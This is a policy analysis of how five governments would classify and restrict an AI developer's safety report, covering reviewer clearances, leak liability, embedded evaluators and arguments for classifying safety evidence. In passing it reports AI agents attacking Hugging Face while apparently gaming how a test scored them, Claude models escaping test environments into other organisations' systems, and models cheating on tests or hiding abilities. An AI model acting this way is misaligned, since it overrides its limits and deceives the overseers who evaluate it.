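All British government information is at least OFFICIAL, so there is no "unclassified" level. The higher tiers are SECRET and TOP SECRET. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) also applies to material that others entrust to the government, and it contains nothing like the American ownership test. If the developer sends its report to the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's copy is automatically at least OFFICIAL.

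Officials can add "-SENSITIVE" to "OFFICIAL" if the information is not meant for publication and would interest hackers, activists or the media, among others. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.1* (2024) explains that a leak could cause moderate, short-term damage to the government, the economy or relations with partners. Officials can also add "COMMERCIAL" if a leak could damage a company or the material is subject to commercial confidentiality. The main text of the report would probably be marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - COMMERCIAL".

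Nobody needs national security vetting to read the report, but government staff and contractors must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a pre-employment check that covers matters such as identity and criminal record. They also need a reason to see the report, and they should normally ask whoever is responsible for it before sharing it outside their organization.

The appendix could end up in a higher tier. The policy puts information at SECRET if a leak would seriously damage the security of critical national infrastructure, and leaking a working method for attacking water plants might do that. People who see SECRET material regularly or without supervision need a more thorough investigation called a Security Check. The COMMERCIAL label can stay, because officials can use it at all three tiers.

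British officials could mark a company's confidential information SECRET for economic reasons. The Cabinet Office's criteria for the tier include serious damage to Britain's prosperity through harm to its commercial, economic or financial interests. If the whole industry depended on a British developer's safety method, officials might have grounds to mark a copy of it SECRET. US officials would have to show damage to national defence or foreign relations.

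The British markings have limited legal force because they come from an administrative policy, not a statute. Most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989 depend on whether a disclosure caused damage or was likely to. The markings also don't apply to the copies on the developer's own servers unless the government has hired the company. The UK government's *PPN 012* (2025), a note for officials who buy goods and services, applies the policy to information that companies create or handle under government contracts.

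### Canada

Canada divides sensitive information according to whose interests a leak would harm. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Handling of Sensitive Information* defines Classified information as material that could injure the national interest, meaning the country's defence and its social, political and economic stability. Material that could injure any other interest is Protected. An undated draft of the policy, published by the LGBT Purge Fund (2022), a Canadian non-profit, explicitly put "corporate" interests in the Protected group.

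An archived copy of the Government of Canada's *Levels of security* divides protected information into three levels. Information is Protected A if it could cause injury to a person, organization or government, Protected B if the injury would be serious, and Protected C if it would be extremely grave. A developer that lost a valuable test method to a competitor might suffer serious injury, which would make the main text Protected B. Protected C might be appropriate if a leak could bankrupt the company.

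According to the current version of the Government of Canada page, people need reliability status for Protected A information and enhanced reliability status for Protected C. The checks for these statuses cover matters such as identity, references and criminal record, and are separate from the clearances needed for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. Companies that hold Protected material go through their own process, called designated organization screening.

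An outside reviewer could go through the same process. The Government of Canada (2025) tells departments that need to share sensitive information with outsiders to set out the screening requirements in contracts or other documents. If the Canadian AI Safety Institute wanted an independent researcher to read the main text, it could therefore ask for reliability status without claiming the report was a national secret. The appendix would need separate treatment, because a leak of the attack steps could harm the country as well as the company. Officials might classify it as Secret, and its readers would then need a clearance.

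### The European Union

The European Commission's 2015 security rules distinguish EU classified information from sensitive non-classified information. EU classified information has four levels, from RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED to TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET. Officials use these levels when disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or a member state. The definition of EU classified information does not require the EU to own or produce it.

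Sensitive non-classified information is material that the European Commission must protect because of a legal duty or because it is otherwise sensitive. It includes information that EU staff must keep confidential under the EU treaties, which specifically mention information about companies. The main text of the report would fall into this category if the developer sent it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Officials could mark it "SENSITIVE" and would have to restrict it to people with a need to know, but those people wouldn't need a security clearance.

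The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so an outside reviewer appointed this way could read the report under the same duty of confidentiality.

The appendix could qualify for classification because an attack on water plants would harm member states. EU rules require readers to hold a clearance only for material marked CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL or higher. Readers of RESTRICTED material need only a reason to see it and a briefing on their responsibilities.

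### China

In the other systems, the government marks a developer's report after receiving it, but in China a state-owned company may have to treat its own report as a state secret from the start. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which supervises companies owned by the central government, issued rules on their trade secrets in 2010. One of these companies, China Telecom, trains its own language models.

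The rules classify trade secrets as "core" or "ordinary". The company marks each document with its name and the level and duration of secrecy, and it signs confidentiality agreements with employees who handle the secrets. But if business or technical information falls within the legal scope of state secrets, the company must protect it as a state secret instead. If the government later widens that scope, a trade secret can become a state secret through the legal procedure.

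The State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence. The appendix to the water plant report might well qualify as a state secret, and so might the main text if officials considered the model's abilities important to national security. Staff whose positions involve state secrets must pass a review before they start. If the report were classified, the company could no longer show it to an outside reviewer on its own authority.

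The 2010 rules don't apply to private developers such as DeepSeek. Their trade secrets remain ordinary commercial property unless the information also qualifies as a state secret. The State Secrets Law, however, applies to private companies and individuals as well as state bodies.

### The same report in five systems

The table shows the likely treatment of the report's main text under each system. For the first four systems, it describes the government's copy. The China entry applies if a central state-owned company wrote the report and the contents are not a state secret.

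| System | Marking | Who may read it | Screening required by the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CUI//PROPIN | People with a lawful government purpose, within the limits of the Trade Secrets Act | None for CUI Basic |
| United Kingdom | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - COMMERCIAL | People with a need-to-know | Basic pre-employment check for government staff and contractors |
| Canada | Protected A, B or C, probably B | People whom the department has a need to share it with | Reliability status, or enhanced reliability status for Protected C |
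| European Union | SENSITIVE | People with a need-to-know | None |
| China | Core or ordinary trade secret | Employees who need it for their work | Confidentiality agreement |

Canada is the clearest example of a system that grades company secrets and screens their readers accordingly. The government can investigate readers because a leak would hurt a company, and can investigate them more thoroughly if the harm would be greater. Britain's system also explicitly covers commercial material, but the basic check on readers is the same for a trade secret as for a routine memo. The EU and Chinese rules protect company secrets mainly through duties of confidentiality.

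The United States has a detailed category for unclassified company secrets but no intermediate background check designed for the people who read them. Its security clearances are for access to classified information. An agency that wants an unclassified safety report read only by people who have passed a background check may therefore be tempted to ask for readers with clearances.

Congress could require a background check for people who read AI safety reports without making the reports secret, as it did with nuclear weapons data. Under the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI), agencies must already follow any stricter controls that a law, regulation or government-wide policy sets for particular information. A new law could set such controls for AI safety evidence and require a check on readers' criminal records, foreign ties and financial interests in competing developers.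 A Canadian reliability check might not reveal those financial interests, which may be what a developer worries about most. The requirement would cover the government's copies, and developers could adopt the same check for reviewers who work with the originals.

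## What a security clearance does when the material is unclassified

A security clearance combines a background investigation, continuing checks, a written promise of secrecy and eligibility to see classified information. The investigation and checks assess the person, so they can provide useful information about a reviewer who reads only company files. Because the secrecy promise covers classified information, it does almost nothing to protect a trade secret. US rules also stop agencies from clearing people who don't need classified information, so a reviewer who will see only a developer's unclassified files normally can't get a clearance for that work.

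### What each part does for a trade secret

The background investigation is the most useful part of a clearance here. Under the "whole person concept" in the federal guidelines reproduced in the eCFR, officials weigh favourable and unfavourable information about a person's past and present. Someone who hides contacts with a foreign intelligence service is a risk to a developer's training methods as well as to military plans. Investigators can also search government intelligence records, which a company can't.

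However, the investigation mainly looks for weaknesses that a foreign state could exploit, while a developer may worry more about its competitors. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which sets the rules for access to classified information, requires a financial disclosure report only from people who regularly see especially sensitive material, such as codes, the identities of covert agents or nuclear weapon designs. Other applicants answer questions about debts and foreign investments, but not about ordinary American shares. A reviewer who owned a large stake in Google could therefore get a Secret clearance and then examine OpenAI. The developer also learns little from the process, because the agency normally tells an employer only whether the person is eligible.

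The checks continue after the agency grants the clearance. Cleared contractor staff face continuous vetting and periodic reinvestigation, according to *NISPOM in 2026*, an article on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net. The contractor rule, which the Department of Defense (2020) added to the federal regulations, also requires them to report certain events, such as foreign travel. These duties apply regardless of what the person reads at work. But continuous vetting covers matters such as arrests and finances, not activity on a company's servers. If a reviewer copied thousands of internal files to a USB stick, the developer would have to detect the copying from its own logs.

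Cleared people must also give investigators written consent to see their financial records, credit reports and foreign travel records. The consent lasts as long as they have access to classified information and for three years afterwards. Investigators can use it in three situations. Two involve a suspected or known loss of classified information, and the third is excessive debt or unexplained wealth. If a cleared reviewer sold a trade secret and bought an expensive house, the agency could look into the reviewer's finances even though no classified information was missing.

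A clearance holder signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government. The government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* explains the form to signers. The form covers classified information, and also unclassified information that meets the standards for classification while an official decides whether to classify it. It does not cover a developer's trade secrets, and the developer could not sue under it because the company is not a party to it.

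To see classified information, a clearance holder also needs an official's finding that they have a need to know. The White House order on classification defines need-to-know in terms of "specific classified information", so no official can make that finding for a company's unclassified report. The developer can therefore refuse to show the report even to someone with a Top Secret clearance.

### Who can get a clearance

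Under section 5.4(d)(5)(A) of the White House order, agencies must establish that a person needs classified information before beginning the clearance process. The person must also need it to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function" (section 6.1(dd)). An outside reviewer a developer hires to read its test results does not meet the first requirement because the results are not classified. The reviewer probably does not meet the second either, since the work is for a company.

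The President's 1995 order similarly allows agencies to request or grant eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". Agencies may not ask for more clearances than they require, and they must end a person's access when the need ends. They also may not clear people solely to make it easier for them to enter or move around a restricted area, if those people have no need for classified information and the agency can reasonably keep it from them. This rule fits outside reviewers particularly well. By the same logic, an agency should not use a clearance as an entry pass to a developer's offices.

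The order applies to "employees", which it defines broadly to include consultants, contractors, subcontractors, licensees and grantees of an agency, and anyone else whom the agency head considers to be acting on the agency's behalf. METR could fall under this definition if it worked for CAISI, the government's testing centre, but not merely because Anthropic had given laptops to METR's staff.

Organizations face further conditions under the contractor rule, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. An organization can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and the organization must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Its senior manager and two security officials must also hold clearances. It must be based in the United States and organized under US law,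 so a British evaluation company could not qualify directly.

If a foreign interest owns or controls part of an organization, officials may also require changes before they clear it. The eCFR lists measures such as special board committees, separate offices for the classified work, and proof that the organization can survive financially without its foreign backers. A safety nonprofit with a large foreign donor might face similar questions.

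A developer with a clearance could try to sponsor its reviewers for clearances, but the rules limit this. *Contingent Offers on an Unawarded Contract*, another ClearedJobs.Net article, quotes the contractor rule's provisions on individual staff. Contractors must limit requests to the minimum number of people needed, can't build up a reserve of cleared staff, and can't request clearances for people who don't work for them. OpenAI could get around the last restriction by hiring a reviewer as a consultant, but the reviewer would then be less independent and would still need a reason to see classified information.

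Under these rules, an agency could clear a reviewer before the classified document exists if the need is foreseeable, such as when the reviewer is due to compare a company's tests with government results in three months. An agency may also clear someone for a single project, as long as it sets an end date and limits access to that project. Some reviewers will already have clearances from other work.

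The White House could argue that everyone who audits a company under the accord is assisting a governmental function, since the administration's task force follows up on the companies' promises. This would satisfy only part of the test, because the auditors would also need to require particular classified information, and most of the files they read will contain none. Auditors also couldn't use a clearance to attract clients, because the contractor rule forbids organizations to advertise their clearances, although they can mention a clearance requirement in job advertisements.

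The White House order makes some exceptions, but none for routine safety reviews. An agency can waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers and certain former officials. In an emergency, it can show classified information to people without clearances in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the country. If intelligence suggested that hackers were about to use a developer's model against a hospital network, officials could warn an uncleared reviewer who was examining that model.

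### Two reviewers leak the same report

Suppose a developer lets two reviewers read its internal report on the model that can break into water plants' control systems. The report is unclassified and contains no government information. Both reviewers sign the developer's nondisclosure agreement. One has never held a clearance, and the other has a Secret clearance because she works part-time for a defence contractor. Each sends the report to a journalist without permission.

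Standard Form 312 doesn't bind the uncleared reviewer because he hasn't signed it. The cleared reviewer has signed it, but she didn't break it by leaking the report, which is neither classified nor under consideration for classification. The government therefore can't use the form to sue her or to claim money she earned from the leak.

It is less clear whether the Espionage Act covers the company's report. The Act's main provisions, which date from 1917 and predate the modern classification system, protect information "relating to the national defense", whether or not anyone has classified it. Courts have generally required that the government keep the information secret. In *United States v. Heine* in 1945, an appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because the armed forces had never tried to withhold that information.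 The developer, however, did keep its report secret. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough when the contents would help a foreign military attack American water supplies, but the argument would be difficult because the government itself had not protected the report.

The clearance doesn't change whether the report relates to national defence, so both reviewers face roughly the same risk under the Act. A prosecutor could use the cleared reviewer's security training as evidence that she understood the danger. This might make her intent easier to prove, but it would not make a company file a government secret.

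The Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply to either of them. It covers federal employees and a few other groups who learn trade secrets through their official work, and the cleared reviewer works for a contractor, not the government. If a CAISSI employee leaked the agency's copy of the report, the Act would apply whether or not the employee had a clearance. The maximum prison term under the Act is one year.

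The Economic Espionage Act applies to everyone, with the same penalties whether or not they hold a clearance, but it may not cover this leak. For an ordinary trade secret theft, prosecutors must show that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. A reviewer who wants to warn the public may have no such aim. If either reviewer sold the report to a competitor, the case would be much stronger, and the maximum sentence would be 10 years. The maximum is 15 years if the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

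Both reviewers have broken their contracts with the company, which can sue them for damages and ask a court to stop further disclosure. A contract suit is probably the most useful remedy for a developer, and it works the same way against both reviewers. US trade secret law protects people who give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. If the reviewers had sent the report to a state attorney general for that reason, the contract could not have made them liable under trade secret law. This protection does not cover sending the report to a journalist.

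Unlike the uncleared reviewer, the cleared reviewer could lose her clearance for releasing proprietary information. Under national guidelines in effect since 2017, officials who decide on clearances can count such a release against a person. The cleared reviewer's other employer, a defence contractor, would have to report damaging information about her to the government, which could suspend or revoke her clearance. She might then lose her job with the contractor.

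The risk of losing a clearance deters researchers from leaking unclassified material, but how much depends on their careers. It matters a great deal to someone who expects to spend 20 years on defence work, and very little to someone who got a clearance for one project and doesn't plan to use it again. A government agency, not the developer, decides whether to act, and it may have no interest in a leak that embarrassed a company without harming national security.

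If the report had instead contained a paragraph about the NSA's classified hacking tasks, the cleared reviewer would have breached Standard Form 312, and both reviewers could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which also applies to people without clearances. Whoever gave that version to the uncleared reviewer would also have broken the rules. A developer that wants both people to work on the same review should remove classified passages before either of them opens the file.

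### What a cleared reviewer can find out

The best reason to clear a reviewer is that the government may know something that contradicts the developer. Suppose a company reports that its model succeeded in 3 of 30 attacks on simulated water plants, and concludes that the model is unlikely to threaten real ones. Suppose also that the NSA ran 40 classified tasks of its own and the model succeeded in 18. An uncleared reviewer could check whether the company counted its successes correctly, but a cleared reviewer with access to both sets of results could also see that the success rate was 10% in one and 45% in the other, and try to find out why.

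The NSA's tasks might have been easier, or its staff might have given the model more time and better tools. The company might also have tested only types of attack that its safety training had already made less likely. Someone who knows both tests in detail is best placed to tell these explanations apart. NSA staff could do this, but they would need full access to the company's methods, and the public would have to rely on their judgement.

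Threat intelligence could help in a similar way. A developer might claim that its security can keep out criminal hackers and assume that no foreign state is trying to steal its models. A cleared reviewer could ask an agency whether that assumption is right. The answer might change the reviewer's assessment even if the developer described its own security measures accurately.

A clearance also lets reviewers challenge a classification under the White House order, which provides for an impartial review and an appeal to a panel from several agencies. A cleared reviewer who thought the NSA had no good reason to classify the total score could object through this process.

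The drawback is that cleared reviewers have more difficulty publishing. The reviewer who compared the two sets of results could not tell the public that the model had succeeded in 45% of the NSA's tasks, and might not be able to tell the developer's board unless its members also had clearances. Even a sentence like "the company's tests greatly understate the risk" could reveal something about the classified results. The reviewer should probably get the agency's approval before publishing such a sentence, which could delay the report or weaken its conclusions.

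A review team can reduce the risk of accidentally publishing a secret by dividing the work between cleared and uncleared reviewers. For example, four uncleared reviewers could finish a public report based on the company's evidence. Two cleared colleagues could then compare it with the classified results and write a separate annex for the government, which would still learn if the public report had missed something important.

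The White House order lets agencies use lighter protection for some information from foreign governments if that matches what the other government requires. People who need the information can then see it without a clearance. If the UK's AI Security Institute shared test results with a US agency in confidence, the agency might be able to show them to an uncleared reviewer, as long as the British terms allowed it.

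### The precedent of critical infrastructure

The US government already clears some people at private companies so that it can warn them about threats. President Obama's Executive Order 13691 of 2015 covers sharing cybersecurity information with the private sector. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *DHS CCIPP* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide who is eligible for a clearance and manage the sharing of relevant classified information with critical infrastructure partners.

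According to the eCFR, the programme covers organizations, such as banks and power plants, whose failure would seriously affect security, the economy or public health. Each organization chooses a cleared contact, who keeps records on its cleared employees and reports to the Department of Homeland Security. The department does much of the work that a contractor's own security officer would normally do. This makes the programme more practical for an organization that needs a few classified briefings a year and has no other classified work.

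A power company's employee can get a clearance to protect privately owned equipment. The employee's daily work may involve almost nothing classified, and the company's plans remain its private property. A reviewer of frontier models could make a similar case for seeing intelligence about hackers trying to steal or misuse those models.

The government clears the power company's employee to show that person classified warnings, not to check the character of everyone who reads the company's maintenance reports. The precedent therefore doesn't support clearing reviewers just to protect company files.

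It is also unclear whether AI reviewers could join. Information technology is one of the critical infrastructure sectors, so a large developer could reasonably argue that it belongs. A small nonprofit that evaluates models doesn't run any infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security might accept it as a "non-federal partner", which the regulation mentions, but the purpose must still be to share cybersecurity information. That purpose would fit a review of a model's hacking skills or of model theft much better than a review of whether a model deceives its users.

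### Reviews that did not rest on clearances

In August 2026, two private organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. Such findings depend on access to the agents' messages and records, and OpenAI could give that access without the government's permission.

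METR has since started investigating Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models escaped from test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method, which includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. A clearance might help if the government had classified intelligence about one of the affected organizations, but it would not help METR get an interview.

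In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators are to read material the company can't publish and then publish their own conclusions. Anthropic's requirements include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, so evaluators can't own shares in the company they review. The clearance process would not normally check for either requirement.

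Anthropic uses three tiers to decide how much to show its evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is in the first tier and METR alone is in the third. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

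Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. Bank inspectors routinely read confidential but unclassified company files, which supports the idea that a clearance is unnecessary. But they have a legal right to see these files, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued agreement.

OpenAI's terms are narrower, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

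Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had switched off a monitor for two days. Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs, get OpenAI's confirmation or leave the incident out. A government clearance would not relax this restriction, because the contract imposes it.

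The main disputes in these negotiations have been about control and independence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concerns that companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. One of NDTV's unnamed sources said information the companies consider vital intellectual property can also be important for judging a model's risks. Investigating the reviewers' backgrounds would not settle whether such information belongs in the public report.

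A security clearance would not remove conflicts of interest either. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, which Tom's Guide mentions, that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An Accenture consultant with a spotless record and a Top Secret clearance could still have a reason not to upset an important partner.

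### Private vetting and supervised rooms

A developer that worries about leaks can have reviewers investigated without a security clearance. With their consent, a commercial firm can check their identity, criminal record, qualifications and previous jobs. The developer can also ask about shares in competitors, other clients and plans to work for a rival, and limit all three in the contract. It can vet foreign reviewers too, whereas foreign nationals can usually get only limited access to classified information, and only if they have special expertise that an agency needs. Private vetting is less likely than a clearance investigation to detect foreign spies because private firms can't search intelligence records.

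The company could also keep the evidence in a supervised room, as OpenAI did in its monitoring pilot. A room limits what even a dishonest reviewer can take away, without requiring a judgement about anyone's character. But reviewers can't easily use their own software or consult absent colleagues, and the company may be able to see what they search for, which might make them hesitate to follow a suspicion about people there. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which an escort in the room would make impossible.

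*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers a wider range of protections. The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It deals with private evaluators, not government regulators, and identifies seven risks, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

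Several of these risks have little to do with a reviewer's honesty, since a trustworthy person can still lose a laptop or fall for a fake login page. The report's recommended principles therefore include giving evaluators only the access they need, setting time limits and assuming that attackers will sometimes get in. The report also uses need-to-know, but the developer and the evaluator can apply it to a trade secret without identifying a governmental function.

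The table compares how well three measures deal with different problems when the evidence is unclassified. The ratings are rough judgements and assume the company enforces its own rules.

| Problem | Government clearance | Private vetting | Supervised room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service recruits the reviewer | Good | Limited | Good for files, weak for what the reviewer remembers |
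| The reviewer sells information to a competitor | Limited | Fairly good | Good for files, weak for what the reviewer remembers |
| A hacker steals the reviewer's password | Weak | Weak | Good if the system works only in the room |
| The reviewer accidentally sends out a file | Limited, through training | Weak | Good |
| The reviewer depends on the company for money | Weak | Good if the company wants to know | Weak |

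The last row shows a problem with leaving all the vetting to the developer. A company has good reasons to check reviewers for links to its competitors, but it may be less concerned about a reviewer who depends on the company's money. Reviewers could address this by publishing their funding and other business with the company.

The measures work best together, because different parts of the evidence need different protection. For the water plant report, the developer could let vetted reviewers read the main text on company laptops and keep the appendix with the attack steps in a supervised room. If the NSA wanted to compare the report with its classified results, it could sponsor one or two members of the team for clearances. The others could keep working without clearances.

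## Whether safety evidence should be classified

US officials can already classify some safety evidence, chiefly the results of their own tests and reports that developers write under government contracts. A new law or a rewritten executive order could extend this to much more of it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some safety evidence would help attackers or rival states.
2. Company secrecy cannot keep it from them.
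3. Classified handling would keep it from them.
4. The gain in security outweighs the loss of outside scrutiny.

All four have to be true. If classified files leaked as often as company files, for example, classification would block public scrutiny without making the evidence more secure.

### What attackers could learn

Some safety evidence, such as the appendix to the water plant report or a plan of a developer's safety filters, would clearly help an attacker. But a lot of it would not. A finding that a model cheats on programming tests, or a record of managers overruling a colleague who wanted to delay a release, may embarrass the company but would be of little use to an attacker.

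The value of a secret also changes with time. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on how companies can protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival would need only one sixty-fourth as much after four years. A secret about what the best model can do therefore loses value each year as other developers build models that can do the same, but instructions for spreading a pathogen stay dangerous for much longer.

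### Whether companies can protect it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain a company's know-how. The experts they consulted thought methods involving people, such as recruiting an employee or listening to a careless conversation, were highly feasible even for the weakest adversaries. The report sets out five levels of protection. The lowest two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as a programme for detecting disloyal staff. The top two include isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. A company might not be able to reach the top two levels without government help.

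It is therefore plausible that company secrecy isn't enough against the most capable states, but less so for criminals and competitors. RAND's findings also concern training know-how, and only some safety evidence resembles it. A company can keep an attack transcript in one place and restrict access to the file, but a trick for getting past a safety filter may fit into one sentence, which an employee can reveal in conversation.

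A criminal case in October 2026 illustrated the threat from insiders. Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record private conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. On 30 September, OpenAI had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that cameras had filmed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that security staff found a second recorder on 5 October in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

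If the allegations are true, an employee tried to capture spoken information without hacking anything, the kind of leak that worried RAND's experts. But the criminal complaint does not say why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, mentioned the case in an interview about commercial and state espionage, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after its installation, so its security partly worked, but nobody knows how many such devices companies have missed.

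Classified handling would have made the alleged plan harder to carry out. Alfozan is a Saudi national, and foreign nationals can rarely see classified information. Secure government rooms also normally ban personal electronics. But OpenAI can ban electronics from a meeting room and check behind its televisions without the government classifying what people say there. The government can also warn a company about spies or help it design a secure building without classifying the company's reports. Vetting is harder to separate from classification, because agencies can't give clearances to people who don't need classified information.

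### Whether classified handling would be safer

Classified information leaks too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. One exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the group published that tool, but many organizations had not installed it by May. The WannaCry attack then used the tool to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

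The CIA lost a large collection of its hacking tools at about the same time. An internal review concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the material. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, who had posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group.

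A failure rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody outside the government can count the secrets that never leaked. Separate networks, vetted staff and the threat of prison surely prevent some thefts that a company would fail to prevent. Still, hacking tools are the closest classified equivalent of the water plant appendix, and two agencies with long experience protecting secrets lost control of theirs.

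Classifying the agency's copy also leaves the developer's original where it was. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing the report from the developer and a 2% chance of stealing it from a classified network. If the two risks are independent, sending the government a copy raises the annual chance of theft from 10% to 11.8% (1 − 0.9 × 0.98). Classification lowers the risk only if the developer also moves its copy to the classified network, or if officials help it improve its security in other ways. The case for classified handling is stronger when the information exists only on a classified network from the start, as the results of an NSA test might.

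### What classification would cost

#### Too much secrecy and too few readers

Officials tend to classify more than they should. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Officials can lose their careers for letting a secret out but rarely get into trouble for marking a harmless page Secret.

A narrow classification guide would reduce the problem. It could require staff to classify working attack steps and unpatched software flaws, but leave scores, dates and the company's conduct unclassified. It could also end each classification after two years unless an official renewed it. Someone outside the agency would still need to check whether staff followed the guide, because most classified documents get their markings from earlier documents rather than from a new decision.

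The shortage of qualified readers is harder to fix. About four million people in the United States are eligible for access to classified information, but very few of them can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Many of the people with that skill work for small nonprofits or universities, and some are foreign nationals. Supporters of classification can reply that the best readers of certain evidence already have clearances. Weapons scientists at the national laboratories can judge much better than METR whether the steps in a nuclear design would work. That is a good reason to let them read weapons transcripts, but not a reason to classify tests of deception or reward hacking, where much of the expertise is outside the government.

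#### No public check

Classification would hide the government's conduct as well as the company's. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the June order on AI testing does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Agencies that regulate drugs and vehicles, by contrast, publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can later examine. Hickok also cites news reports that, days after the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI is a civilian body, so secrecy may spread well beyond the classified benchmark.

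Hickok concedes that keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Supporters of classification could add that Congress's intelligence committees can read classified results and that inspectors general can investigate abuses. These are good reasons to hide the test tasks, but not to hide from the public how long a review took, whether the company had to change its model or how it could appeal. A committee member who finds a problem in a classified report can't explain it to voters.

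Secrecy might also protect a careless developer. An official who wants to spare an important supplier embarrassment can withhold an entire report on weak safeguards by citing the security details in it, and a reader without a clearance can't check whether those details justified the decision.

#### An advantage for companies that know the rules

In September 2026, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter asking it to publish its testing framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers because smaller ones must work without knowing the rules. Constantin reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

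The White House could answer that small developers don't need the framework yet, because their models are unlikely to reach the threshold. That might justify showing the test tasks to only a few companies. It is a weaker reason to restrict a description of the procedure, which a growing company may need when it plans its next model or talks to investors.

The framework is unclassified, so the White House could remove this advantage in a day by publishing it. Classifying the framework would make the advantage last longer, because a start-up would need clearances to read the rules.

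#### Findings that developers cannot use

Hickok also warns that developers without clearances may not learn how the government rated their own models. This would be odd for a safety programme, since the company's engineers are usually the ones who can fix a model.

The best reply is the NNSA's list of warning signs for Anthropic, which shows that officials can turn some classified knowledge into practical advice. But the list took a year of testing, and the June order allows no more than 30 days. An agency could save time by deciding before the test what it would share. In the water plant example, it could agree to tell engineers which type of equipment the model attacked and which safeguard failed, but not which foreign group inspired the task.

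#### Conflicts with state disclosure laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The law defines these developers as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. If federal officials classified a developer's results, the company might seem forced to break either state law or federal rules.

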